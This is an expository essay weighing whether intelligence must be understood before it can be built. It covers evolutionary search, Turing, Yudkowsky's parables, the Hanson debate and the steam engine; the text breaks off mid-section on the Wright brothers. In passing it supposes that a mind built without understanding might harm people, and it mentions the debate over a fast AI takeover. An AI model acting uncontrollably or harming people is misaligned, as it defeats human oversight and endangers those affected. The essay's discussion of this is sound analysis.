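# Must intelligence be understood before it can be built? The case for and against evolving AI

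## What it means to build something by search instead of design

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people do by thinking. Researchers have long disagreed about how much they need to know about thinking before they start. Some say nobody will build a thinking machine without first working out how thinking works. Others say a process that tries enough candidate machines and keeps the better ones may produce a working mind that its makers cannot explain. Natural selection produced human brains this way, without any understanding of how they work.

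The disagreement rests on a distinction between two ways of making things. In *design*, an engineer uses a theory of how parts behave to work out an arrangement that will do the job. In *search*, a person or a computer generates candidates and keeps those that score well, without deriving the solution from a theory. Most engineering mixes the two, but the neural networks behind modern AI depend heavily on search. A neural network is a large web of simple arithmetic units, and during training a computer adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review of how engineers use such networks, quotes a 2019 *Guardian* editorial that contrasts them with passenger jets. Engineers design a jet in all its details, and after a crash investigators can in theory reconstruct every step that led to it. Nobody designs a trained network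 that way, and according to the editorial nobody could debug one that way "even in principle". That phrase is too strong, because anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it, although it is difficult to work out what the numbers mean.

### Necessity, economy and control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued for understanding intelligence first in a 2008 essay, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, which lists evolving an AI among the ways people persuade themselves that they can build one without knowing how intelligence works. *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a 2012 discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, includes the claim that anyone who wants to make progress must truly understand what they are trying to make. A commenter replies, "You can build things you don't understand," and adds that this is routine in machine learning.

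Both lines could be true, because "must" is doing several jobs. At least three different claims are in play:

- The *necessity claim*: nobody can build intelligence until somebody understands it.
- The *economy claim*: people can build intelligence without understanding it, but at a far higher cost.
- The *control claim*: if people build a mind without understanding it, they cannot reliably predict or steer it.

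These are separate claims, not stronger and weaker versions of one. The economy claim contradicts the necessity claim, since it grants that a mind can be built without being understood. The control claim also matters only if this is possible. The claims need different evidence as well. A single mind built without being understood would refute the necessity claim. The economy claim concerns the ratio of the resources two approaches require, so a critic has to estimate both. Evidence about control has to come from how finished machines behave, regardless of how easy they were to make.

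People arguing about this question switch claims without noticing. Suppose someone asserts that intelligence must be understood before it can be built, and an opponent cites natural selection as a counterexample. The reply that evolution needed billions of years is true, but it supports a different claim, that understanding makes building more economical. If the opponent then proposes using a very large computer, the reply is that nobody could trust the result. That may also be right, but it is a claim about control, and nobody is defending the original assertion any more. The other side makes a similar mistake when a system works although no one can explain it, and its admirers conclude that explanations were never worth having, ignoring economy and control.

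*How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, treats intelligibility as a matter of degree. If intelligence turns out to be hard to understand, the paper argues, progress will be gradual. Developers will rely on black-box methods and tricks copied from the brain, because repeating evolution's search would take too much computing, and the resulting systems will be too complicated to prove things about or to control in advance. On this account, low intelligibility affects how quickly AI is built and how safe it is, but does not prevent it from being built.

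### What there is to understand

"Understanding" is also ambiguous, because a builder might understand any of three things: the task, meaning what counts as thinking well; the search process, meaning how it generates, scores and selects candidates; or the artefact that the search returns. *Mechanistic understanding* of an artefact means knowing the parts and steps by which it produces its behaviour, well enough to predict what changing a part would do.

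A builder can understand the search process without understanding the system it produces or the task that system performs. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) describes this situation. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to follow every line. After training, the network consists of millions of connection strengths, or weights. The programmer can inspect any of them and still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. The builders of networks that play the board game Go didn't need a theory of the task either. People have written Go instruction books for centuries without reducing good play to a short set of rules, but the game's rules determine who won, and that was enough to train networks that beat world champions.

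Lillicrap and Kording suspected that trained networks are hard to understand for a fundamental reason. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Lillicrap and Kording knew of no such summary for Go, nor for recognising photographs, where attempts to shrink trained networks had stalled at around 100,000 adjustable numbers. They argued that most of what a capable system contains comes from the world, which is full of particulars. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and no principle yields these facts. This is a good argument against short summaries, but it is less decisive against mechanistic understanding as defined above, which requires knowing the effect of changing a part, not describing the whole on one page. Engineers understand airliners in this way without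 a three-rule summary. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allowed that somebody might one day find a compact language for what networks do.

They also argued that a builder who knows only the process (the learning rule, the layout of the network and the measure of error) can make different networks, while someone who has only the finished weights can use the network for the job it already does.

### How the search runs

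*Simulated evolution* is search by repeated copying, random variation and selection inside a computer. The candidates may be programs, circuits or networks. One generation goes like this:

1. The computer holds a *population* of candidates, say a hundred. Each has a genome, a string of numbers or symbols that specifies it.
2. It makes copies with random changes (*variation*). It may alter a symbol here and there, or splice together pieces from two parents.
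3. It runs each new candidate and gives it a score. The rule for scoring is the *fitness function*.
4. It keeps the hundred best of the old and new candidates and deletes the rest (*selection*). The survivors are the population for the next generation.

The genome need not look like the product. The book chapter *Evolutionary Computing* describes a program by the zoologist Richard Dawkins that draws treelike figures called biomorphs. Each figure grows from nine genes, one of which, for example, sets the width. Each gene has a value from −9 to +9, so if the values are whole numbers, there are about 323 billion possible genomes. Variation changes these nine numbers, but anyone judging the results looks at the drawing.

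None of the four steps refers to how a candidate works. Computer scientists call this kind of search *black-box* optimisation, because the algorithm gains information about the problem only by trying candidates and receiving their scores.

*Gradient descent*, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts a single network. The computer measures the network's error on some examples and calculates, for every adjustable number (or *parameter*), whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It then changes all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. This method requires an error that varies smoothly with the parameters, but when that condition is met, it usually takes far less computation than random mutation. It is still a form of search, because nobody derives the final parameters from a theory of the task.

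### Twenty hidden bits

How well search works depends heavily on the score. For example, suppose someone hides a string of twenty bits, each a 0 or a 1. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, such strings, so if the only reply to a guess is "right" or "wrong", random guessing takes about a million tries on average.

Keeping a list of past guesses, so that none is repeated, halves the figure to about 524,000, which is the best possible average. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys the relevant theorems. When the score shows only whether a guess is right, a problem specialists call "Needle" (as in a haystack), the best possible average over a set of N strings is (N + 1)/2 guesses, because a wrong guess rules out one string and gives no hint about the others. This bound covers every black-box method, so evolution can do no better here than working through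 a list. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes from the bound that any evolutionary algorithm's search time on this problem must grow exponentially with the length of the string.

Now let the reply be the number of correct bits. The searcher flips one bit at random, keeps the change unless the count falls, and tries again. Doerr and Doerr (2013), in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, analysed this procedure, which amounts to evolution with a population of one. Take the worst start, with all twenty bits wrong. The first flip is bound to help. Later, when k bits are still wrong, a random flip hits one of them with probability k/20, so the next improvement takes 20/k flips on average. Adding up the waits from k = 20 down to k = 1 gives

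20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/20) ≈ 72 flips.

The last bit alone accounts for twenty of these. From a random start, with about half the bits already right, the average is about 58.

The details of the method matter much less than the score. An algorithm closer to textbook evolution, which gives every bit its own small chance of flipping in each round, needs at most about 196 rounds on average, by a bound in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (2019). Someone who works through the string from left to right needs at most 21 guesses. All of these are far fewer than half a million, and the gap widens quickly as the string gets longer. For a hundred bits, flipping takes about 519 tries from the all-wrong start, while random guessing against a right-or-wrong score takes about 10^30.

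The difference comes from knowledge, which the searcher gets through the score. Whoever counts the correct bits must be able to measure how close each guess came, and the searcher learns a little of this from each count. A more detailed score provides more information. If the bits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 points and so on, and the searcher knows which bit carries which value, the total for one guess reveals exactly which bits are right. The searcher then needs at most two guesses, and Doerr gives an average of just under two. Design is the case where someone already knows the string and needs only one guess.

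A defender of the necessity claim might reply that the understanding was there all along, in the fitness function. The reply is partly right, because a score does contain knowledge of the task, but it may contain none of the artefact. An examiner can mark a mathematics paper without knowing anything about the candidate's brain. It is harder to mark the early stages, when there is nothing on the page yet, and here the toy problem makes search look easier than it is. Nobody knows how to count the correct bits in a half-finished mind, and a score that rises in the wrong direction leads the search away from its goal. It therefore matters a great deal how much one must know about thinking to write a score that climbs in small steps from no intelligence to a lot of it. In another respect, the toy problem may make search look too hard, because it has a single right answer and there may be very many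 ways to build a mind. If any of a thousand strings would do, random guessing would succeed after about a thousand tries instead of a million.

### Turing's child machine

Most of these points are already in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether an interrogator asking typed questions could tell them from people. The test doesn't rely on a theory of thinking, which Turing declined to define. In section 3, on which machines may take part, he wants to admit a machine that works even if its operation "cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors" because they arrived at it largely by experiment. He then restricts the test to digital computers because, if every technique were allowed, a person grown from a single skin cell might qualify as a machine.

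In Section 7, Turing explains how makers could end up in that position with a digital computer. He guessed that a good player would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that at this rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested programming a child's mind, which he hoped would contain rather little mechanism, and educating it. On this account, learning takes less work than design, which is the opposite of the economy claim.

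Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and try another. In his comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. (Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Alan M Turing* quotes a 1948 text in which he had already described a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes.) He expected the experimenter to be faster than nature because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent judge should be able to measure it faster. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. Tracing a cause requires some mechanistic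 understanding, so even in Turing's scheme understanding makes the search faster, though the search could go on without it.

Turing also saw the problem of the uninformative score. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted other channels, such as orders in a symbolic language. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and since many behaviours probably would, he thought random trials were better than systematic ones.

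Turing wrote that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", yet may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He thus separated prediction from knowledge of the inside, which the control claim ties together, but he left open how far prediction can go without that knowledge. He opened section 7 by conceding that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and his only experimental evidence was one child machine, which had learned a few things by a method he considered too unorthodox to count as a real success.

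## The parable of artificial addition: the argument that understanding must come first

Turing expected the teacher of a child machine to be ignorant of much that went on inside it. Yudkowsky thought such ignorance was why AI research kept failing, and he argued this with a parable in his 2007 essay *Artificial Addition*.

The people in the parable can add but don't know how they do it, because they evolved the ability and never had to learn it. (One reader remarked that real people are like this with grammar, choosing correctly between "I" and "me" without knowing the rule.) Their engineers want a machine that adds. Since nobody knows what addition consists of, experts type in facts such as "seven plus six equals thirteen", with each of the two numbers ranging from zero to a hundred, which makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. The machine gives an error message for two hundred plus two hundred.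 Philosophers argue that it only simulates addition. The leading experts think it will be at least a century before a calculator can add as well as a twelve-year-old.

Everybody in the parable has a plan for building a better adding machine. Some people want to enter more facts. Others want a machine that learns how numbers are related by looking at sets of apples, as children do. Others want one that reads ordinary language and collects sums from the Web. Some would evolve an adder, because nature did it that way. Some are waiting for computers as powerful as the brain, which they predict will arrive on 27 April 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. Others would scan a brain neuron by neuron and simulate the circuitry that adds, or train a neural network to do arithmetic without understanding how it does so.

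They all lack the insight that a number can be a row of digits rather than an opaque token called "thirty-seven", which lets a machine add column by column. In binary, the machine adds three digits in each column, one from each number and one carried over from the column on the right. It writes a 1 if an odd number of the three are 1s, and carries a 1 if at least two of them are. Three binary digits allow only eight cases, so eight lines of instructions are enough for numbers of any length. Yudkowsky mentions that a real processor handles numbers as ordered structures of 32 bits. A lookup table for every pair of such numbers would need 2^64 entries, or about 18 billion billion.

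Someone who knows this rule can see what is wrong with most of the plans. Entering more facts only extends the table, and a table of sums for numbers up to a million needs about a trillion entries. A machine could get the same facts from apples or the Web without people typing them in, but it still has only a table as long as it stores each number as an opaque token. A faster computer only allows a bigger table.

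The parable treats evolution, brain scanning and network training too much like the other plans. Any of these three might produce a device that really adds, including sums that nobody had given it, and researchers have since trained networks that do. Yudkowsky objects that the people who carried out these plans still wouldn't know what addition is. But he stipulates that his characters evolved the ability to add, so their own brains are adders that nobody understood when they evolved. The parable therefore begins with a case in which evolutionary search succeeded without understanding, although it presumably took far longer than any engineer could wait.

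Yudkowsky drew two morals from the parable. The first is that a person or a machine can repeat knowledge without being able to generate it, as the calculators do with sums and a student might do with the statement that light is waves. The second is that people who call arithmetic "emergent" and people who call it "unknowable" are both refusing to admit that they lack an insight somebody could have. Nobody in the parable tries to find out what makes "twenty-seven" more than a black box. Yudkowsky thought that finding such an insight could take years of studying the problem from every angle, and that neither universities nor venture capitalists were set up to fund that work.

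### The burglar alarm

The parable is invented, so it is not evidence about the actual history of AI. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and offered an example from AI, the graphical models that the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*.

Suppose your burglar alarm goes off, and you conclude that there was probably a burglar. Then you hear that there was a small earthquake near your home, and you conclude that there probably wasn't. Ordinary logic cannot represent this change of mind. If "the alarm went off" and "alarms mean burglars" together prove that there was a burglar, they still prove it whatever premises are added. Researchers invented dozens of "non-monotonic" logics, in which new premises can cancel old conclusions, and according to Yudkowsky they had to keep patching them to agree with common sense.

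In a graphical model, the programmer draws an arrow from each cause to its effects and attaches probabilities. Here one arrow runs from "burglar" to "alarm" and another from "earthquake" to "alarm". To take some invented figures, let burglars come on one night in 100 and earthquakes on one night in 1,000, independently, and let the alarm sound whenever either happens and at no other time. The probability of an alarm on a given night is then

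1 − 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.01099,

and the probability of a burglar, given an alarm, is 0.01/0.01099, or about 91%. Now add the earthquake. It would have set off the alarm by itself, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglar, and the probability falls back to 1%. Nobody had to write a rule about earthquakes as an exception to burglars. The change follows from the arrows and the laws of probability.

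Graphical models also save space, much as the carrying rule does. A complete table of probabilities for thirty yes-or-no facts needs over a billion numbers, but a graphical model needs at most 120 if each fact has at most two direct causes.

Graphical models of causation are a good example of an insight that replaced many patches, but they did not settle everything in their field. One commenter on the essay described a case in which an assassin poisons the king's coffee and a bodyguard responds by adding an antidote. Either substance alone would kill the king, but together they are harmless, so he survives. The commenter argued that, under a definition of causation by Pearl and Joseph Halpern, the poison caused the king to survive, because he would have died if the bodyguard had added the antidote to unpoisoned coffee. Someone replied, correctly, that the bodyguard would have added nothing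 without the assassin, but the commenter's point was that the definition allows one to hold the bodyguard's action fixed. The commenter still considered graphical models among the biggest advances in decades in thinking about causes.

The example is also weaker evidence for the necessity claim than it looks. Yudkowsky wrote that Pearl's insight is indispensable "to problems that require it", which is true almost by definition. People reasoned sensibly about alarms and earthquakes long before Pearl wrote his book, using brains that nobody had designed. The history of the patched logics shows that one attempt to program such reasoning by hand went badly until somebody understood it better, but evolving the ability or training a machine to have it would be a different attempt.

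### The blindfolded shooter

Yudkowsky ended the 2007 essay with a stronger claim: "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." He compared people who build without understanding to someone who fires blindfolded at a distant target and insists that nobody can prove the next shot will miss. If nobody can show what is wrong with an idea, he argued, its owner doesn't know enough to hit a small target in a vast space of answers.

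Taken literally, this is the necessity claim, and it has exceptions. People sometimes fix a radio by thumping it, without knowing what was wrong. The claim makes more sense as a rule about odds, which is how some readers took it. One remarked that a random shot will almost certainly miss but is still more likely to hit than no shot. Another thought the best option was to shoot systematically, which would take "exponentially many bullets".

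Yudkowsky's comparison with a blindfolded shooter holds if the shooter learns nothing from a miss, like someone guessing twenty hidden bits who is told only whether the whole guess is right or wrong. But if a friend calls out how far each shot fell from the centre, the blindfold matters much less. Natural selection had similar feedback, because animals that did slightly better tended to leave slightly more offspring. The comparison therefore depends on there being no useful feedback on the way to intelligence, and Yudkowsky gave no argument for that in the essay.

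A different reader compared building general AI to William Tell shooting an apple off his son's head, where a near miss could be worse than not shooting. Someone objected that Tell must have practised on safer targets. The reader agreed that practice was necessary but said it wasn't sufficient. Their exchange is about control, since both assume that general AI can be built.

### Five proposals and a concession

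Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* opens with a conversation in which an acquaintance praises neural networks because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky answers that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it cannot be what makes the networks work. He then lists five common proposals for building AI:

1. Work out how many operations the brain performs per second, buy a supercomputer to match, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
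2. Wait for the Internet to become so huge and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Give a computer a very large number of common-sense facts and let it reason about how they are related.
4. Scan the brain until the details of every area are known, and build a duplicate.
5. Assemble a really huge amount of computing power and evolve an AI.

All five approaches let people believe that they can do without a theory of intelligence, a belief he called "not necessarily false". He wrote that duplicating the brain and evolving an AI "will eventually work" if people pursue them for long enough and with enough resources. Evolving one might require a computer the size of the Moon and the simulation of a quintillion planets. He did not say that the supercomputer, the Internet or the store of facts would eventually work.

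This gives up the necessity claim. Yudkowsky instead defended the economy claim, with a comparison to alchemy. Alchemists memorised long lists of things one could do with acid and complained about how difficult it was to make the Philosopher's Stone. Once scientists understood what substances are made of, the work became much easier and they could better tell what was possible. Working without insight, he wrote, "makes everything difficult and tedious and annoying". He defended the control claim in the opening conversation, telling his acquaintance that even someone who managed to build an AI without understanding it could not predict a good outcome and that, for all the builder knew, it would "go out and slaughter orphans".

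Yudkowsky had already made the economy claim in *Re: Singularity* (1998), a message to a mailing list for futurists. He doubted that anyone would have the computing power to run a thousand evolving AIs before they had enough to build one AI that could improve itself.

A commenter on the 2008 essay objected that Yudkowsky kept making evolution too slow. When two parents mix their genes, a population can search faster than it can by mutation alone, by a factor proportional to the square root of the genome's length. If that factor were exactly the square root, it would be a thousand for a genome of a million units. Yudkowsky replied that he had based his estimate on how long evolution took on Earth, not on a calculation. This is a reasonable place to start, but the economy claim compares the effort of evolving intelligence with the effort of understanding it, and he had no estimate of the second.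 Chemistry took much less effort than alchemy would have, but nobody in 2008 knew how many people would have to work for how many years to develop the equivalent for minds.

Yudkowsky also disliked what these proposals do to people's thinking. He described someone who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and would arrive as soon as somebody spent the money. He called this imagining "hitting the AI problem with a really big rock". He thought people who plan this way come to treat their own ignorance as evidence that intelligence is impenetrable. He was probably right about this habit, but a careless thinker may still propose a plan with enough brute force to work.

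Another commenter replaced "intelligence" with "consciousness" throughout the argument and asked whether AI researchers must also understand consciousness before they build anything, since nobody understands that either. Yudkowsky replied that this would be perfectly legitimate to say to someone trying to build an artificial consciousness. His reply is consistent, but it assumes that the builder must understand whatever the machine is supposed to have. The champion Go networks evaluated positions well, although their builders had no theory of how to do it.

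### Does intelligence have a short theory?

Yudkowsky chose an unusually favourable example, because the theory of addition is short, exact and complete. One reader made it even shorter by using tally marks, where adding |||| and ||| just means pushing them together. If intelligence has a similar theory, it would be foolish to use a search that needs a Moon-sized computer to find it. If it doesn't, there may be no alternative that needs much less computation.

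A commenter on the 2008 essay wrote that the universe doesn't have to "make all problems amenable to insight", and that there are only so many short programs. It is true that most strings have no short description. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. But we can infer little about intelligence from this, because the human brain was not picked at random from all possible strings.

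The economist Robin Hanson made a better objection. He and Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI might improve in late 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson warned against overrating insight. He wrote that some systems "can just be a mass of details", and that the only way to master them is to master the details. He argued that anyone who counts on powerful insights should also ask how often they come and how many are needed, and he did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that this mixed up two questions, whether compact insights exist and whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time. He wanted to take them separately and in that order. That is the right order for the philosophical question, but the claim that understanding first is more economical depends on both answers, because a theory that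 takes five centuries to find would not save money.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated much of this in 1998. Hanson argued that if AI progress came mostly from half a dozen big insights, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who read and understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was far from true, he thought that many small insights must matter more. Yudkowsky replied that the essential idea of general relativity fits into two sentences (gravity is a curvature of space-time, and a freely falling object follows a straight line through it), but understanding them takes years. This is a good answer because it shows that a theory can be short and still hard to learn.

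He also listed some of AI's big insights, including the idea behind neural networks, which is to let many small trainable elements capture a pattern that nobody has programmed explicitly. But this insight is about the search process, not the finished network or its task. If such insights count, people could use a great insight to build a thinking machine and still have no theory of thinking.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both drew lessons from Douglas Lenat, the AI researcher who wrote EURISKO, a program that improved its own rules of thumb. Lenat concluded that researchers had found most of the big advances and should now collect small pieces of knowledge, so he started Cyc, a huge hand-made store of common-sense facts. Hanson thought he had a point. Yudkowsky said in 1998 that Cyc had failed in all its major goals, and that Lenat had succeeded with a big insight and then failed with many small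 ones. Cyc looks much like the lookup table in the parable, so its failure supports Yudkowsky's argument. The failure is less of a problem for Hanson than it seems, because a mind may still need a great deal of content even if Cyc's method of adding it was wrong.

By 2008 Hanson was distinguishing a system's *architecture*, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its *content*, the many small features that people can add or replace. It was "pure fantasy", he wrote, to think that raw data and the right mathematical architecture would produce human-level intelligence. Nobody could build a working cell or a developed economy that way. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby doesn't grow up on raw data. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that parents then direct their attention to useful ones and tell them many things.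 Yudkowsky expected an AI to start with much less built in, although it would need some basic rules for reasoning from evidence. Hanson thought such rules wouldn't take it very far unless it also found a way to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knows. (Large language models later got much of their content from human writing, and a commenter in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found the importance of computing power surprising on Yudkowsky's models.)

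Hanson also calculated that twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective, would together improve it by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. He considered this "nowhere near enough" for a single AI project to grow within weeks from something nobody notices into something that can take over the world. But a factor of a million might be plenty for building a mind, so the calculation bears more on the debate about sudden takeover than on whether understanding has to come first.

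Hanson's historical evidence is more useful. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart understood better than almost anyone how computers could help people to think, and his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But the team did not become radically more productive than everyone else. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because such tools also depend on thousands of small insights from the people who build and use them. According to a later summary of his views by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson expects intelligence, too, to be a collection of many tools, none of them fully general, that improves through many small advances.

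Yudkowsky wrote that he had exhausted himself on a walk asking how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights", how much was unavoidable detail, and why he believed what he did about it, but he did not give a proportion. He called the human brain a haphazard product of evolution, so he and Hanson agreed that the one known example of human intelligence is a mess. They disagreed about whether the mess is necessary. A theory of intelligence could be simple even if a theory of the brain would have to be enormous, just as the carrying rule is simple no matter how messily the brains in the parable add.

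A prior question is whether "intelligence" names one thing. A reader of the 2007 essay compared it to the size of a tree. The tallest redwood is taller than the tallest sequoia, but the sequoia has more mass, and neither height nor mass is the one true measure of size. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend a similar view of machines. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and to make errors that few people would make. On this view, intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure intelligence with one number, but less of a problem for anyone who wants one theory of it, because a single learning rule can produce very uneven abilities when applied to uneven experience.

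Some critics doubted that researchers had to choose between insight and trial and error. A commenter on the 2008 essay compared AI to Edison's thousands of failed light bulbs and predicted that a researcher would have the decisive insight only after 10,000 failed AI programs. Another, Jed Harris, wrote that most AI researchers had long since outgrown the proposals Yudkowsky attacked; work on neural networks, for instance, had led serious researchers to study statistical learning directly. Yudkowsky largely agreed, and said that his criticism applied mainly to projects that aimed at general intelligence. He admired work in which researchers could state, at least in the abstract, what kind of regularity an algorithm "assumes and exploits". That standard is much lower than a theory of intelligence, and a researcher can meet it without being able to explain any particular thing the algorithm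 has learned.

### The case for intelligibility now

Yudkowsky still thinks people can understand intelligence, but his explanation of how they might build it no longer depends on this. He and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the book, grants that attempts to understand intelligence led to years of dead ends, and that recent progress came from finding ways to "grow" AIs. It gives four reasons to think intelligence is nevertheless intelligible in principle.

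People who declare a natural phenomenon beyond understanding have usually been wrong. Many scientists and philosophers once believed that no one could ever explain life by chemistry and physics, and chemists and biologists proved them wrong. This is good evidence that what is mysterious today may eventually be understood, but not that a short theory will explain it. Biologists explained living cells by working out a huge number of details, as Hanson would have predicted.

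Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the regularity of intelligence. Every human being has it, and more or less the same genes that produced brains able to chip hand axes produced brains that invented nuclear reactors. If every task needed its own principle, people would have had to evolve a special brain region for reactors. This counts against the idea that intelligence is a collection of unrelated tricks. But people with much the same genes went many thousands of years without building a reactor, and the main change in that time was in what they could learn from one another. The regularity may therefore lie in a general ability to learn, with most of the useful detail coming from outside.

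Scientists know about single neurons, and everybody knows about people, for instance that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice. Yudkowsky and Soares think there must be a level between the two to discover. Some patients with amnesia tell the same joke again and again in the same words, which suggests a stable calculation that somebody could trace. They add that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can, so there must be some structure to know. But she does so without any mechanistic understanding, which, as with Turing's teacher, is a reason to doubt that prediction always depends on knowing the parts.

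Their main reason is that researchers have already made progress. People have long felt that simple explanations are better, but "my neighbour is a witch" sounds simpler than the equations of electromagnetism. The principle of *minimum message length* makes the idea precise. To compare two hypotheses, count the bits needed to state each one, and add the bits needed to record the observations with its help:

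total length = L(H) + log₂(1/P(D|H)),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and P(D|H) is the probability it gives to the data. Suppose each observation could come out in 1,024 ways. Witchcraft would explain any of them equally well, so it gives each a probability of 1/1,024, and every observation costs 10 bits. A physical law that gives the actual result a probability of one half costs 1 bit per observation. After a hundred observations the law has saved 900 bits, and it wins if its equations take fewer than 900 extra bits to write down.

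This is real understanding of part of the task, and nobody got it by scanning brains or evolving programs, but it falls well short of instructions for building a mind. The formula helps to choose between hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. The most general version, the Solomonoff prior, covers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight, but no computer can calculate it exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention Deep Blue, the chess computer whose programmers wrote its code by hand and could inspect every part of it. People understood the machine completely and it beat the best human player, but it could only play chess.

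Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some intelligent systems may have no short explanation. A large language model might produce the same behaviour through machinery in a thousand different places, and scientists might still find it hard to understand after decades of study. The two writers compare this to a burning log. People may never be able to predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away, but they learned what fire is and how to control it.

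Yudkowsky and Soares say the main argument of their book doesn't depend on whether people can understand AI, because a superhuman machine that no human could ever understand could still kill everyone. Intelligibility matters to them because it bears on whether people could one day build such a machine safely, which is the control claim. They still compare AI to alchemy, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, but for a different reason. The alchemists in his earlier essay could not make what they wanted, whereas today's developers can make powerful systems but, in their view, do not know how to make them safe.

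## The steam engine and the aeroplane: how much theory came before the machine

The steam engine is a better test than alchemy of whether people can build a working device before they have a theory of it, because alchemists never made gold. Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, had an engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a design that used much less fuel in 1769. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824. Physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, around 1850, when steam engines had been in use for nearly 140 years.

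Carnot wrote in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that steam engines drained England's mines and forged its iron, yet their theory was "very little understood" and people tried to improve them "almost by chance". He wrote that mechanics, by contrast, covered every case in advance for machines driven by water, wind or muscle, and he wanted a similarly complete theory for heat.

Newcomen and Watt still had some understanding of how their engines worked. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Watt realised that the water also chilled the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam was wasted reheating it. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot. Watt had no general theory of heat, but he had a mechanistic understanding of the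 engine, in that he knew its parts well enough to predict the effect of changing one.

Carnot asked whether engineers could go on improving engines for ever. He imagined an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold condenser to the hot furnace. Suppose someone has a better engine, which gets more work from the same heat. Part of that work could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the furnace, and the rest would be free. The pair could do this for ever, which is impossible, so no engine can beat the ideal one. In the form that later physicists gave it, the limit is

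maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold)/T(hot),

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100°C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 40°C (313 degrees) can turn at most 16% of its heat into work. With steam at 200°C the limit is 34%.

Inventors had been looking for something better than steam to drive their engines, such as air or alcohol vapour. Carnot's argument implies that between the same two temperatures the choice doesn't affect the maximum efficiency, so they would do better to look for ways to use hotter steam. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's ideal cycle when he designed his engine in the 1890s, although he had to depart from it to make the engine work. This supports the economy claim, because a theory that rules out hopeless designs saves a great deal of work, but it doesn't support the idea that the theory had to come first.

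Carnot's theory was partly wrong. He thought heat passed through an engine without being used up, whereas an engine converts some of it into work. In *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, the philosopher of science Norton (2021) also finds a contradiction in Carnot's ideal process, which has to be in perfect balance and yet move. Later physicists repaired the argument and kept its limit on how efficient an engine can be.

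### What the Wright brothers knew

Carnot named John Smeaton among the creators of the steam engine. Smeaton also published a paper on windmills and watermills in 1759. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, others used that paper to derive a number for the pressure of moving air. This number, called Smeaton's coefficient, misled Wilbur and Orville Wright when they designed their first gliders.

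The Wrights built on a century of other people's work. *The Wright Brothers* (Culick, 2003) traces the conventional layout of an aeroplane to George Cayley, who sketched it in 1799. Cayley separated lift from thrust, so the wings don't need to flap if something else pushes the machine forward. Otto Lilienthal measured the lift and drag of many wing shapes, and flew gliders until a crash killed him in 1896.

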